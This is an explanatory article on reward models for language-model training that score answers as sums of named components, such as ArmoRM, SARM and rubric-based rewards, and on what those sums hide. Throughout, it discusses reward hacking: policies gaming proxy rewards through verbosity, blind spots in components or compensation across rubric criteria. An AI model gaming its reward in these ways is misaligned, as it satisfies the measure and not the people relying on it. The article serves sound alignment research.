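# Reward models built as sums of readable components, and what the sums conceal

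## What a reward model does, and what building it from readable parts means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to reflect how good people would find the answer. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. The reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores are based on human judgments, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

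Developers use a second model because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and getting two presentable poems. There is no answer key to show which is better, but readers can say which they prefer, and developers can collect those preferences in large numbers.

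Most reward models score an answer without showing how they reached the score. Some researchers instead build reward models from named components, such as honesty, correctness or length. These models score the answer on each component and add up the scores, so that a person can see the parts that make up the total.

### From pairs of answers to a number

Each example in preference data usually consists of a prompt, an answer the labeller preferred and an answer the labeller rejected. Labellers make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable labellers can disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The choice of pairs also matters. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a model about format and refusals but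 little about subtle truthfulness.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks item a over item b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score R gives the form in general use:

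P(a beats b) = sigmoid(R(a) − R(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

To produce the scores, developers take a pretrained language model and add a layer that converts its internal state at the last token (the last word-fragment of the text) into a single number. They run both answers of a pair through this network and adjust it to reduce the loss −log sigmoid(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher and 1.31 when the rejected answer does, so training pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the human choice.

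The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the result. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and a reward of 3 on a cooking question need not mean the same as a reward of 3 on a legal one.

The data also don't record whether accuracy, tone or detail made one answer better than another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the reward model is instead trained on patterns across the whole dataset: if many preferred answers happen to be polite or detailed, training may raise the reward for politeness and detail on all prompts, including those where neither affected the choice.

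### Selecting answers and training on them

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Researchers like this method for experiments because they can test a reward model without choosing the many settings of a training run.

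Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by the AI company DeepSeek. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. For the same four rewards, the adjusted values are about 1.4, −0.7, 0.4 and −1.2.

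Both methods compare answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero point does not matter in either. They differ in how far they move the distribution of answers from where it began. Researchers measure that movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probability to every output and grows as those probabilities diverge. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a proof that best-of-n selection can move the distribution by no more than log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for sixteen samples. Reinforcement learning typically moves it much further, as Lambert notes. To keep the policy near its starting point, developers usually reduce the reward by a penalty proportional to the KL divergence.

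### Reward hacking

A reward model is only a proxy for what people value. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Suppose a reward model gives too much credit for length. Best-of-n selection will keep the wordier candidates, and reinforcement learning will make the policy wordier. Both processes favour high scores, which is enough to produce this effect without representing the flaw or aiming at it.

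*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains the selection case through the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder for an item of uncertain value tends to be the one who overestimated it most. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many answers is likely to be one whose score is too high, and the effect grows as the system draws more answers.

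Training adds a further difficulty, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, high reward and real quality tend to go together. As optimisation continues, the policy begins to write answers unlike those in the preference data. The reward model has to extrapolate to score these answers, and surface features that used to accompany quality can dominate the scores. Unlike an overfitted model, which does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, a policy that hacks its reward has become better at earning reward on new prompts as well as old ones.

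An imperfect reward does not always lead to this outcome. Wahi points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every answer but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it does no damage. The harm depends on whether the errors affect the answers that optimisation favours. Khalaf and colleagues call hacking inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, but their theorem shows only that, as selection becomes more intense, true quality either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Quality could therefore improve steadily, decline from the start, fall and then rise, or follow the familiar pattern of rising and then falling.

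### The reward as a sum

A reward model built from components writes its output in the following form, for a prompt x and an answer y:

R(x, y) = w₁(x)·s₁(x, y) + w₂(x)·s₂(x, y) + … + wₖ(x)·sₖ(x, y)

Each s is the score of one named component, and each w is the weight on that score. The rule is additive, so each component contributes its own term to the total regardless of the other components' scores.

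Using the summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula splits every comparison into one contribution from each component. In an invented example, a model gives correctness a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1. Answer a scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for clarity, and answer b scores 0.5 and 0.9. Correctness moves the comparison by 0.8 in favour of a, and clarity moves it by 0.5 in favour of b. The margin is 0.3 in favour of a, so the model gives a 57% chance that a person would prefer a. These two contributions fully explain how the model got from the component scores to that figure.

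Additive models differ in how they treat the weights. The simplest use the same weights for every prompt. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) ask a language model simple questions about an answer, such as whether it is easy to read or informative, and use logistic regression to fit a single weight per question to human preferences.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, consider fixed weights too rigid, because safety needs a heavy weight when a prompt could easily draw out a dangerous answer but hardly matters in a request for help with mathematics. Their reward model, ArmoRM, uses a small network, called a gate, to set the weights from the prompt. The total is still additive for any given prompt, because the gate never receives the answer. If the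 weights also depended on the answer, how much one component adds to the total could depend on the level of another, and a list of weights would no longer fully describe the model. Rubric-based rewards go further and change the components themselves, using a different checklist for each prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward from such a checklist as the same kind of weighted sum.

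A third design replaces the weight with a curve. Statisticians call the result a generalised additive model, and it has the form

R = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + fₖ(sₖ)

where the data determine the shape of each function f. With a constant weight, every extra hundred words must add or subtract the same amount. A curve can reward length up to a point and penalise it afterwards. To inspect such a model, a person looks at one plot per component. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes a limit: the curves are usually smooth, and smooth curves fit abrupt jumps poorly. A rule that an answer earns nothing below some threshold of accuracy would be an awkward case. The curves also leave the basic restriction in place, since the contribution of length still cannot depend on whether the answer is correct.

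### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

Another approach is to train an ordinary black-box reward model and try to explain it afterwards. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) applies two standard tools, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each word of an answer contributed to a model's output. For one preferred answer, about coping with stress, LIME assigned 0.087 to "calm", 0.078 to "alcohol" and 0.072 to "mindfulness". Such figures can expose a crude fault, but a person still has to guess what the reward model responded to, since "alcohol" could get a positive score whether the answer warns against drinking or invites it.

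A more basic objection is that a simple model fitted to a complicated reward function to explain it is usually not equivalent to the original, as Jenner and Gleave (2022) observe in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. The policy trains on the original, so it can still exploit anything the simple model leaves out. Their method also explains the reward function after it is built, but avoids this mismatch by searching among reward functions that provably rank policies in the same order as the original and displaying the simplest one it finds.

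A model that is readable by construction has no such gap, because the sum a person inspects is the reward the policy receives. The additive form is one way to build such a model. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a related approach, in which the reward model must base its judgment on concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. The approach uses a selection rule to choose which concept labels are worth paying people to supply.

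In most of these models, however, a person can read only the last step, which combines the component scores into a total. A large neural network produces those scores, and its workings are as opaque as those of any other reward model. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the score labelled "correctness" measures correctness.

### What the readable kind is supposed to offer

Proponents claim that such a model is easier to audit. Wang and colleagues, introducing ArmoRM, imagine a reward model that gives an answer a high score, 40% of it for helpfulness and 60% for length. That breakdown suggests a bias towards long answers, which a single number would have hidden. Auditors can also check the reward model before anyone trains a policy on it. Jenner and Gleave argue that the alternative, training a policy on the reward and watching how it behaves, can be expensive and, if the policy turns out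 badly, leaves it unclear whether the reward or the training was at fault.

A component's percentage share of a score is meaningful only relative to a reference point, because preference data determine only the differences between rewards. Go and colleagues provide a reference point by shifting every component so that the average training answer scores zero. Even then, the shares can look odd when components pull in opposite directions. In the invented comparison above, correctness supplies more than 100% of the margin.

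The next benefit is steering. A developer who found the bias towards length could reset the model so that helpfulness makes up 100% of the score, without new preference data. This removes the bias only if the helpfulness score does not itself rise with length.

Go and colleagues' boldest claim is that their reward model resists reward hacking. They argue that an ordinary reward model can learn any accidental pattern in its training data, whereas theirs can only put weights on a few features that people chose because they are meaningful. This argument is good for the weights but weaker for the feature scores, since a language model that rates "informativeness" may also have blind spots, and a policy can find them during training.

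How much these benefits are worth depends in part on what the sum hides. Clear writing may add a lot to a correct answer but do harm in one that recommends a lethal dose. When one component's value depends on the level of another, the two interact, and an additive rule has no term for interactions. The rule also lets an answer make up for failing on one component by scoring well on others, and an auditor could read every weight correctly without noticing that this had happened. The benefits also depend on how far a policy can exploit the components, either by raising a component's score without improving the quality it names or by neglecting components that are hard to raise in favor of easier ones. Finally, a model that may only add up named components could predict people's preferences less accurately than one free to use anything in the text, and a developer choosing between them needs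 to know how large that loss is.

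## Building the reward from a fixed set of attributes

A developer who wants to use the same list of components for every prompt has to choose the components, score answers on each one, and set the weights. Fitting the weights takes little computation. Most of the work goes into producing the scores. The four main designs do this by questioning a general-purpose language model, training on ratings, training on a comparison for each attribute, or extracting features from a network and naming them afterwards.

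### Thirteen questions and a length

Go and colleagues wrote thirteen questions about qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy, readability, detail, bias and repetition. For each question, they gave a language model the conversation and a description of both ends of a scale from 1 to 10, and asked it for a score. A fourteenth component, the length of the answer in tokens, needs no language model.

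Interpreting the weights requires knowing which way each scale runs. Components named after faults are scored in reverse. On "biased", 1 means "very biased" and 10 means "not biased at all", so a positive weight means that people preferred the unbiased answers.

Raw marks on different questions are hard to compare, because a model might give nearly every answer an 8 for readability but spread its accuracy marks widely. The researchers therefore rescaled each component to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the training data. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one set of fourteen scores from the other. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from these differences, with a penalty on large weights to keep only the components that mattered most.

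Training changes only those fourteen weights, not the language model that answers the questions. For that model, Go and colleagues tried both GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller open model with 3 billion parameters. They took 20,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, one of conversations with an AI assistant and one of replies to Reddit posts.

One example asks what a person can create with Java programming. One answer is a sentence about writing applications, and the other is the single word "Robots". Multiplying the differences in the published scores by the weights fitted for GPT-3.5 gives the sentence a lead of 0.42 from factual accuracy, 0.23 from detail and 0.17 from helpfulness. The scores differed most on attention to the user's context, by 2.4 standard deviations, but this adds only 0.10 because the weight is 0.043. Readability adds nothing because the two answers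 tied on it.

Those weights come from GPT-3.5's scores. When Flan-T5 answered the same questions, context had the largest weight, 0.420, and the weight on readability fell from 0.184 to −0.120. Most of the scores rise and fall together, so each weight reflects what a component adds once the regression has accounted for the other thirteen. The −0.120 is therefore not evidence that people dislike readable answers.

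Researchers have since built much larger versions of this design. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long document on how the models should behave. With help from Claude Opus 4.7, they turned it into 329 items, each with a definition, a scale and guidance for the judge, the language model that does the scoring.

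A higher score on an item must always mean more of the behaviour it names, so feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft have separate items. A single scale from soft to harsh would have its best value somewhere in the middle, and a constant weight cannot reward a middle value above both extremes. Some behaviours cannot be scored from the answer alone. An answer that agrees with the user may be sincere or flattery, so the judge compares it with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed.

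The experiments used 89 of the items, mostly those on which answers to the test prompts differed. The language model being trained scored the items and ranked the answers, and the researchers fitted linear weights to its rankings, so this stage needed no human comparisons. They then changed selected weights by hand. Raising the reward for conservative arguments and lowering it for liberal ones by the same amount made the answers of three open models more conservative, even on political topics left out of training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful, so changing the weight of one item can affect several behaviours.

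### ArmoRM: nineteen heads and a gate

Scoring an answer with Go and colleagues' model takes thirteen runs of a language model, while ArmoRM, the gated model of Wang and colleagues, produces all its scores in a single pass through one network.

The reward model learns to score the attributes from ratings. Many preference datasets began as ratings on a scale, which their makers later converted into pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The conversion loses information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, so Wang and colleagues used the original ratings.

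They began with a frozen copy of Llama-3 8B, an open language model that other researchers had already trained as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. For each prompt and answer, they took the network's hidden state at the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers. They then fitted nineteen linear regressions, each predicting one kind of rating from that list. Each regression is called a head, and its output is one component score. The fitting was light enough to run on an ordinary processor.

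The choice of components followed from the available data. Five heads come from HelpSteer, a dataset that 200 annotators in the United States rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Five come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, and five more concern computer code. One covers safety. The other three are overall scores from three further datasets. One of the UltraFeedback heads is also an overall score, so four of the nineteen heads name no particular quality. A reader who sees a large weight on one of these four can tell that some rater liked answers of this sort, but not why. The researchers rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1. They kept near-duplicate heads separate, including two for helpfulness, because the raters had followed different instructions.

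Most of the heads turned out to rise with verbosity. The researchers corrected each one by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity head:

s′ᵢ = sᵢ − λᵢ · s(verbosity)

Each λ was chosen so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with the verbosity score over the answers in UltraFeedback. This removes the correlation only across that dataset as a whole, so a head may still favour long answers on some kinds of prompt.

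The next step was to train the gate, a network with three hidden layers. It takes in the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs nineteen nonnegative weights that sum to one. The reward is the sum of the corrected scores, each multiplied by its weight.

The researchers fitted the gate to ten preference datasets with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping the language model and the heads frozen. They also fitted β, a number that multiplies the reward inside the formula. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to one, the rewards of two answers can differ by about one point at most, so without β the model could never predict a preference with more than about 73% probability.

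The following example uses invented numbers and only three heads besides verbosity. Answer A is long and careful, while Answer B is shorter and less safe. The last two columns give the gate's weights for a medical question and a mathematics question.

| Head | λ | A | B | A corrected | B corrected | Weight, medicine | Weight, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
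| Correctness | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Safety | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Verbosity | – | 0.60 | 0.20 | – | – | – | – |

On the medical question, A's reward is 0.15 + 0.11 + 0.45 = 0.71 and B's is 0.18 + 0.13 + 0.30 = 0.61. Multiplying the difference of 0.10 by β = 10 gives 1, which corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person would prefer A. If two answers to the mathematical question had these same head scores, A's reward would be 0.56 and B's 0.62, and the predicted chance for A would fall to 35%.

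The corrections also give verbosity a weight, which the gate's output doesn't show. It equals minus the sum of each gate weight times its λ, which in the example is −0.20 for medicine and −0.35 for mathematics. A is more verbose than B by 0.4, which lowers its score relative to B's by 0.14 on the mathematical question. Without that deduction A would have won by 0.08, so an auditor who looked only at the gate's output would miss the attribute that decided the comparison.

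The example also shows that ArmoRM lets an attribute's weight depend on the prompt, but not on the answer's other scores. An extra 0.1 on the correctness head adds 0.04 to the reward on the mathematical question and 0.02 on the medical question, whether the medical answer scores 0.9 or 0.1 for safety. Because the gate takes only the prompt as input, it cannot give less weight to an answer's other merits when the answer is unsafe.

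A single head can still learn interactions between attributes. If GPT-4 sharply marked down fluent answers whenever they were false, the head for the overall score could learn to do the same. The reward would then depend on fluency and truth in combination, but this dependence would be inside the network and not visible in the nineteen weights.

The gate is also a neural network, so a person can read its weights for any one prompt but has no single list that covers them all. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, consider this too opaque and propose fixed weights that need no training. They chose ten safety rules with GPT-4's help from a pool of 100, had the open model Llama3-70B rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on every rule, and trained a model with ten heads to reproduce the ratings. Each rule's weight depends on the entropy H of its ratings, a measure of how evenly they spread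 over the scale. Entropy is zero when every answer gets the same score and highest when all scores are equally common. The weight is

wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/2) / (e^(−H₁/2) + … + e^(−H₁₀/2))

so a rule whose entropy is one unit higher gets about 61% of the weight.

Li and colleagues chose the formula because rules with higher entropy were worse at picking out the answer people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two datasets. They also offer a theorem that training would push the weight of a high-entropy rule towards zero anyway. However, the theorem takes "maximally entropic" to mean that the rule does not score preferred answers above rejected ones. High entropy alone doesn't imply this, since a rule could spread its scores evenly over the whole scale and still rank every pair correctly. The theorem therefore shows that uninformative rules get little weight, but the evidence that high-entropy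 rules are uninformative comes from ten rules, all about safety.

### Concept bottlenecks: paying for the most useful labels

ArmoRM relied on existing ratings. For a new list of attributes, someone has to supply the labels. Labeling one pair of answers on ten attributes for each of UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts would take about 640,000 judgments. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* describes a method that needs fewer.

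A concept bottleneck is a layer with one unit for each named concept, and all information must pass through it to reach the output. This one has ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. An existing language model, LLaMA-2 7B, turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. One small network predicts the concept scores from that list, and another sets the concepts' weights from the prompt. The reward is the weighted sum, as in ArmoRM, but the weights can be negative, so the model can penalise verbosity without a separate correction.

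The two designs also differ in training. ArmoRM's gate starts training on preferences only after its heads are finished. In the bottleneck model, both networks train together on labels for which answer is better overall and which is better on a given concept. The model represents each concept score as a normal distribution instead of a single number, so it also estimates the score's uncertainty.

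In each round of training, the system uses that estimate to choose a batch of new labels to collect, where a label covers one concept on one pair of answers. The best selection rule in the experiments was expected information gain. Suppose that several plausible versions of the model each predict which of two answers is more honest. If half give the first answer a 90% chance and half give it 10%, their average is 50%, which has the maximum uncertainty (one bit of entropy), while each version's own prediction is much less uncertain (0.47 bits). The difference, 0.53 bits, is how much information the label is expected to provide. If every version gives 50%, the average is just as uncertain but the difference is zero, so the label is expected to add little, perhaps because the two answers are about equally honest.

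The model learned the concepts fastest when it requested labels by this rule. Requesting those with the highest variance made no clear difference compared with choosing at random. Accuracy in predicting overall preferences was about the same under every rule, so the rule improved only how well the concept scores matched their labels.

The experiment used GPT-4o in place of human annotators, and the researchers computed the overall preference labels as a linear combination of its concept labels. A weighted sum of concepts was therefore the right form for these data by construction, so the result is not evidence that people's preferences take that form. The savings also disappeared when the researchers replaced LLaMA-2 with Llama-3 8B, whose internal states already tracked the concepts so closely that extra labels hardly helped. They suspect that UltraFeedback was in Llama-3's original training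 data. They raise a similar worry about ArmoRM, whose underlying network had already been trained on preference data, which makes it hard to tell how much the attribute ratings added.

### SARM: components from inside the network

In the three designs so far, researchers name the attributes first and then look for scores to match. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model, or SARM, which starts with features the network already computes and leaves naming them until the end.

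A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a hidden state using a few features from a very large set, and to reconstruct the hidden state from them. Each number in a hidden state usually mixes many meanings, so researchers use sparse autoencoders in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

Zhang and colleagues ran 50 million stretches of web text through a Llama-3 model and trained the autoencoder on hidden states from halfway up the network. They used only the state at the last token of each sentence, so that the features would summarise whole sentences instead of responding to single words. For the 8B model, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, and at most 192 can be active at once.

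To turn this into a reward model, they discarded the upper half of the language model and attached the part of the autoencoder that computes the features. They froze that part and trained the lower half of the language model, together with one weight per feature, on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The reward is the sum of each active feature's strength times its weight.

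The researchers named the features only after they had finished the model. They ran it on another preference dataset, collected the passages that activated each feature, and asked GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common. Feature 58353, which has a positive weight, responds to calculations and programming. Feature 17289, which has a negative weight, responds to harmful or illegal advice. Some features activate too rarely to get a description.

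Naming the features last makes sense because their meanings can change during training even though the autoencoder is frozen. Training changes the layers below the autoencoder, so a feature may respond to different text in the reward model than it did in the original language model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a match between features and human concepts. GPT-4o labelled one feature as ethical considerations, but the passages the feature responds to include a stock offer to answer further questions as well as a warning about asking for sensitive information by email.

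SARM uses the same weights for every prompt, so its last step is easier to interpret than ArmoRM's. Each feature responds to the prompt and answer in combination, so a single feature can stand for something like detailed instructions given in reply to a dangerous request. The weights can also be edited. When the researchers multiplied the weight of the feature most closely tied to safety, the rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose and the other rewards stayed almost unchanged.

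Other methods of discovering components also produce ones that are hard to name. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, subtract the hidden state of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one for about 550,000 pairs, then find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a component, which gives 2,048 for a small model and 4,096 for a larger one. A new user's choices on a few examples then determine the weights. To find out what the components measure, Luo and colleagues tested the top 100 on benchmarks with labelled attributes. In the small model, the same component did best on both humour and user-friendliness. The directions are chosen for how much the differences vary along them, so a direction need not match exactly one quality that people have a word for.

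One component in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) is even harder to use because it responds both to needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to blow up a balloon, and to explicit instructions for violence or crime. A developer who changed its weight to reduce needless refusals would also change the penalty on dangerous answers.

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by searching among descriptions that are in words from the start. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes features that set it apart. After removing duplicates and rare features, the method keeps those that most help a second language model predict the texts. The researchers drew 50 features from 1,000 preferred answers in each of Go and colleagues' two datasets and used them in place of the fourteen hand-picked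 components, with broadly similar accuracy. The selection does not use information about which answer people preferred. This keeps biases in human choices from shaping the list, but it also means the method can select features that describe the texts well but have no bearing on their quality.

### How the four designs compare

| Design | Labels needed besides preference pairs | Who chooses the components | What produces the scores | Weights |
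|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional preference model | None | The researchers who write the questions | An unchanged language model | Fixed |
| ArmoRM | Ratings on 19 scales | The makers of the rating datasets | Linear heads on a frozen reward model | Set for each prompt |
| Concept bottleneck | Comparisons on each concept, for selected pairs | The researchers who name the concepts | A small network on top of a language model | Set for each prompt |
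| SARM | None | The autoencoder, with names from GPT-4o | Frozen autoencoder on retrained layers | Fixed |

The compositional model needs few labels, but it has to call the questioning model repeatedly to score each answer. Reinforcement learning with groups of eight answers would need 104 of these calls for each prompt. The other three designs require most of their work at the start, to collect ratings, label concepts or train the autoencoder, and then score each answer in one pass.

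When researchers choose the components, the list is short and its purpose is clear, but the model has no component for anything they forgot. ArmoRM's list comes from datasets built for other purposes, so it has five heads for code and one for safety. SARM is less likely to leave something out, but it has tens of thousands of components that nobody chose.

Opaque networks produce the component scores in all four designs, but the designs differ in what a person can check the scores against. For the compositional model, a person can answer the same question about the same text and compare scores. For ArmoRM and the bottleneck model, a person can check the scores against labels, but where a language model supplied the labels, agreement shows only that one model has learned to imitate another. A SARM feature has no correct value to check against, and its name is a guess based on examples.

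A fixed list also has to be general. It can include correctness, but not a requirement specific to one prompt, such as giving the right maximum dose of a particular drug.

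## Building the reward from a checklist written for each prompt

Developers turned written rules into rewards before anyone wrote a separate checklist for each prompt. In 2022, DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow with a list of rules, and Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a language model gives feedback on answers according to a fixed set of principles.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) gives a simplified rule for scoring answers to requests that a model should refuse. A short apology with a statement of inability gets 7 points and loses one for each bad trait, such as a judgmental tone. A refusal containing disallowed content gets the lowest mark, 1, however polite it is. The researchers used such rules to fit a safety reward that takes only simple statements about the answer as input, and added it to a reward model trained for helpfulness alone.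 A sum can always give disallowed content the lowest mark only if the penalty for it outweighs everything else an answer could earn.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the same four criteria for every prompt: correct, complete, concise and helpful. The resulting model did worse than one trained on criteria written for each prompt.

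### Scoring an answer by hand

A rubric reward takes four steps. Someone, or a language model, writes a list of criteria for the prompt. Each criterion gets a weight, which is negative if it describes a mistake. A judge then decides whether each criterion holds for the answer, and a formula adds up the weights of those that do:

R(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Each c is 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 if it answers no. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this the standard choice, with negative results set to zero. If the rubric has a single criterion, "matches the known answer", the formula reduces to the reward that developers already use for mathematics problems. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some researchers also use rubrics to supplement this right-or-wrong reward, penalising faulty steps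 in mathematical reasoning that it would accept.

The table below shows a rubric from Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset, with the wording shortened. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous.

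The two answers are invented. Answer A calls for caution, applies the formula to the patient's values, and recommends giving all 780 mEq in four hours. Answer B recommends about 150 mEq and explains that a full correction at once could go too far, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
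| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | No | No |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis needing caution | 2 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Does not mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | Yes | No |

The positive weights add up to 22. A earns 5 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 9 points and B earns 5 + 4 = 9, so both get a reward of 9/22, or 0.41. Training would treat A, which recommends five times the reference dose, the same as B, which gets the dose right. A makes up for the wrong dose by meeting easier criteria, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation.

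The tie depends on the weights. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers with one weight per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, their name for common mistakes. They also rephrased each pitfall so that avoiding the mistake earns the points. With those weights, A gets 0.38 and B gets 0.49. B scores higher mainly because the pitfall, worth a fifth of an essential criterion in the original rubric, is now worth nearly as much as one.

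The wording of a pitfall also has to match the sign of its weight. The medical pitfall above describes a mistake, so its weight should be negative. But a chemistry rubric in the same paper gives a weight of −1 to the criterion that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. An answer that avoids the mistake meets this criterion and so loses a point. Making both weights positive would fix the chemistry rubric, but the medical rubric would then reward the mistake.

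*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives credit for each mistake an answer avoids and divides by the total size of all the weights, positive and negative. In the example, A and B would both get 10/23, or 0.43. If negative results are not raised to zero, this formula only shifts and rescales the first formula's result for any one prompt. GRPO cancels such changes, so the two formulas produce the same training signal. Raising negative results to zero changes the signal, because a policy then gets no extra reward for turning a very bad answer into a slightly bad one.

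Developers can set the weights in other ways. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists weights assigned by rubric designers, learned from preference data, derived from correlations among criteria, or changed during training. It also finds that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally to the reward.

### One verdict per criterion, or one for the whole list

Gunjal and colleagues call the method described so far explicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion and the formula combines them. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the question, the answer and the whole rubric, then returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. They instruct the judge to consider all the criteria "holistically", and no one has to choose numerical weights.

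Explicit aggregation lets an auditor see which criteria an answer met and how many points each one added. With implicit aggregation, the auditor can read the criteria but not how the judge combined them. The judge can also combine them in ways that a sum cannot. For example, it could give answer A the lowest rating because of the overdose, however good the arithmetic was.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes a statistical argument for judging each criterion separately. Suppose a judge compares two stories on ten equally weighted criteria, and one story is more original. In an overall comparison, the difference in originality counts a tenth as much as it would in a comparison on originality alone, and differences in style or coherence can cancel it. The overall verdict carries roughly a hundredth as much information about originality, because the information falls with the square of that fraction.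 The analysis is informal and assumes that the judge is equally noisy in both kinds of comparison.

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, however, implicit aggregation did better overall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical policy on HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science policy on GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice questions. Compared with a policy trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric, implicit aggregation raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. Policies trained by either method beat the untrained model and its standard instruction-tuned version. The researchers describe fixed weighted sums as more controllable and easier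 to interpret, but brittle and hard to tune.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to match GPT-4o-mini's preferences in particular would score better than it should. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions is better evidence of real improvement, because those questions have known answers.

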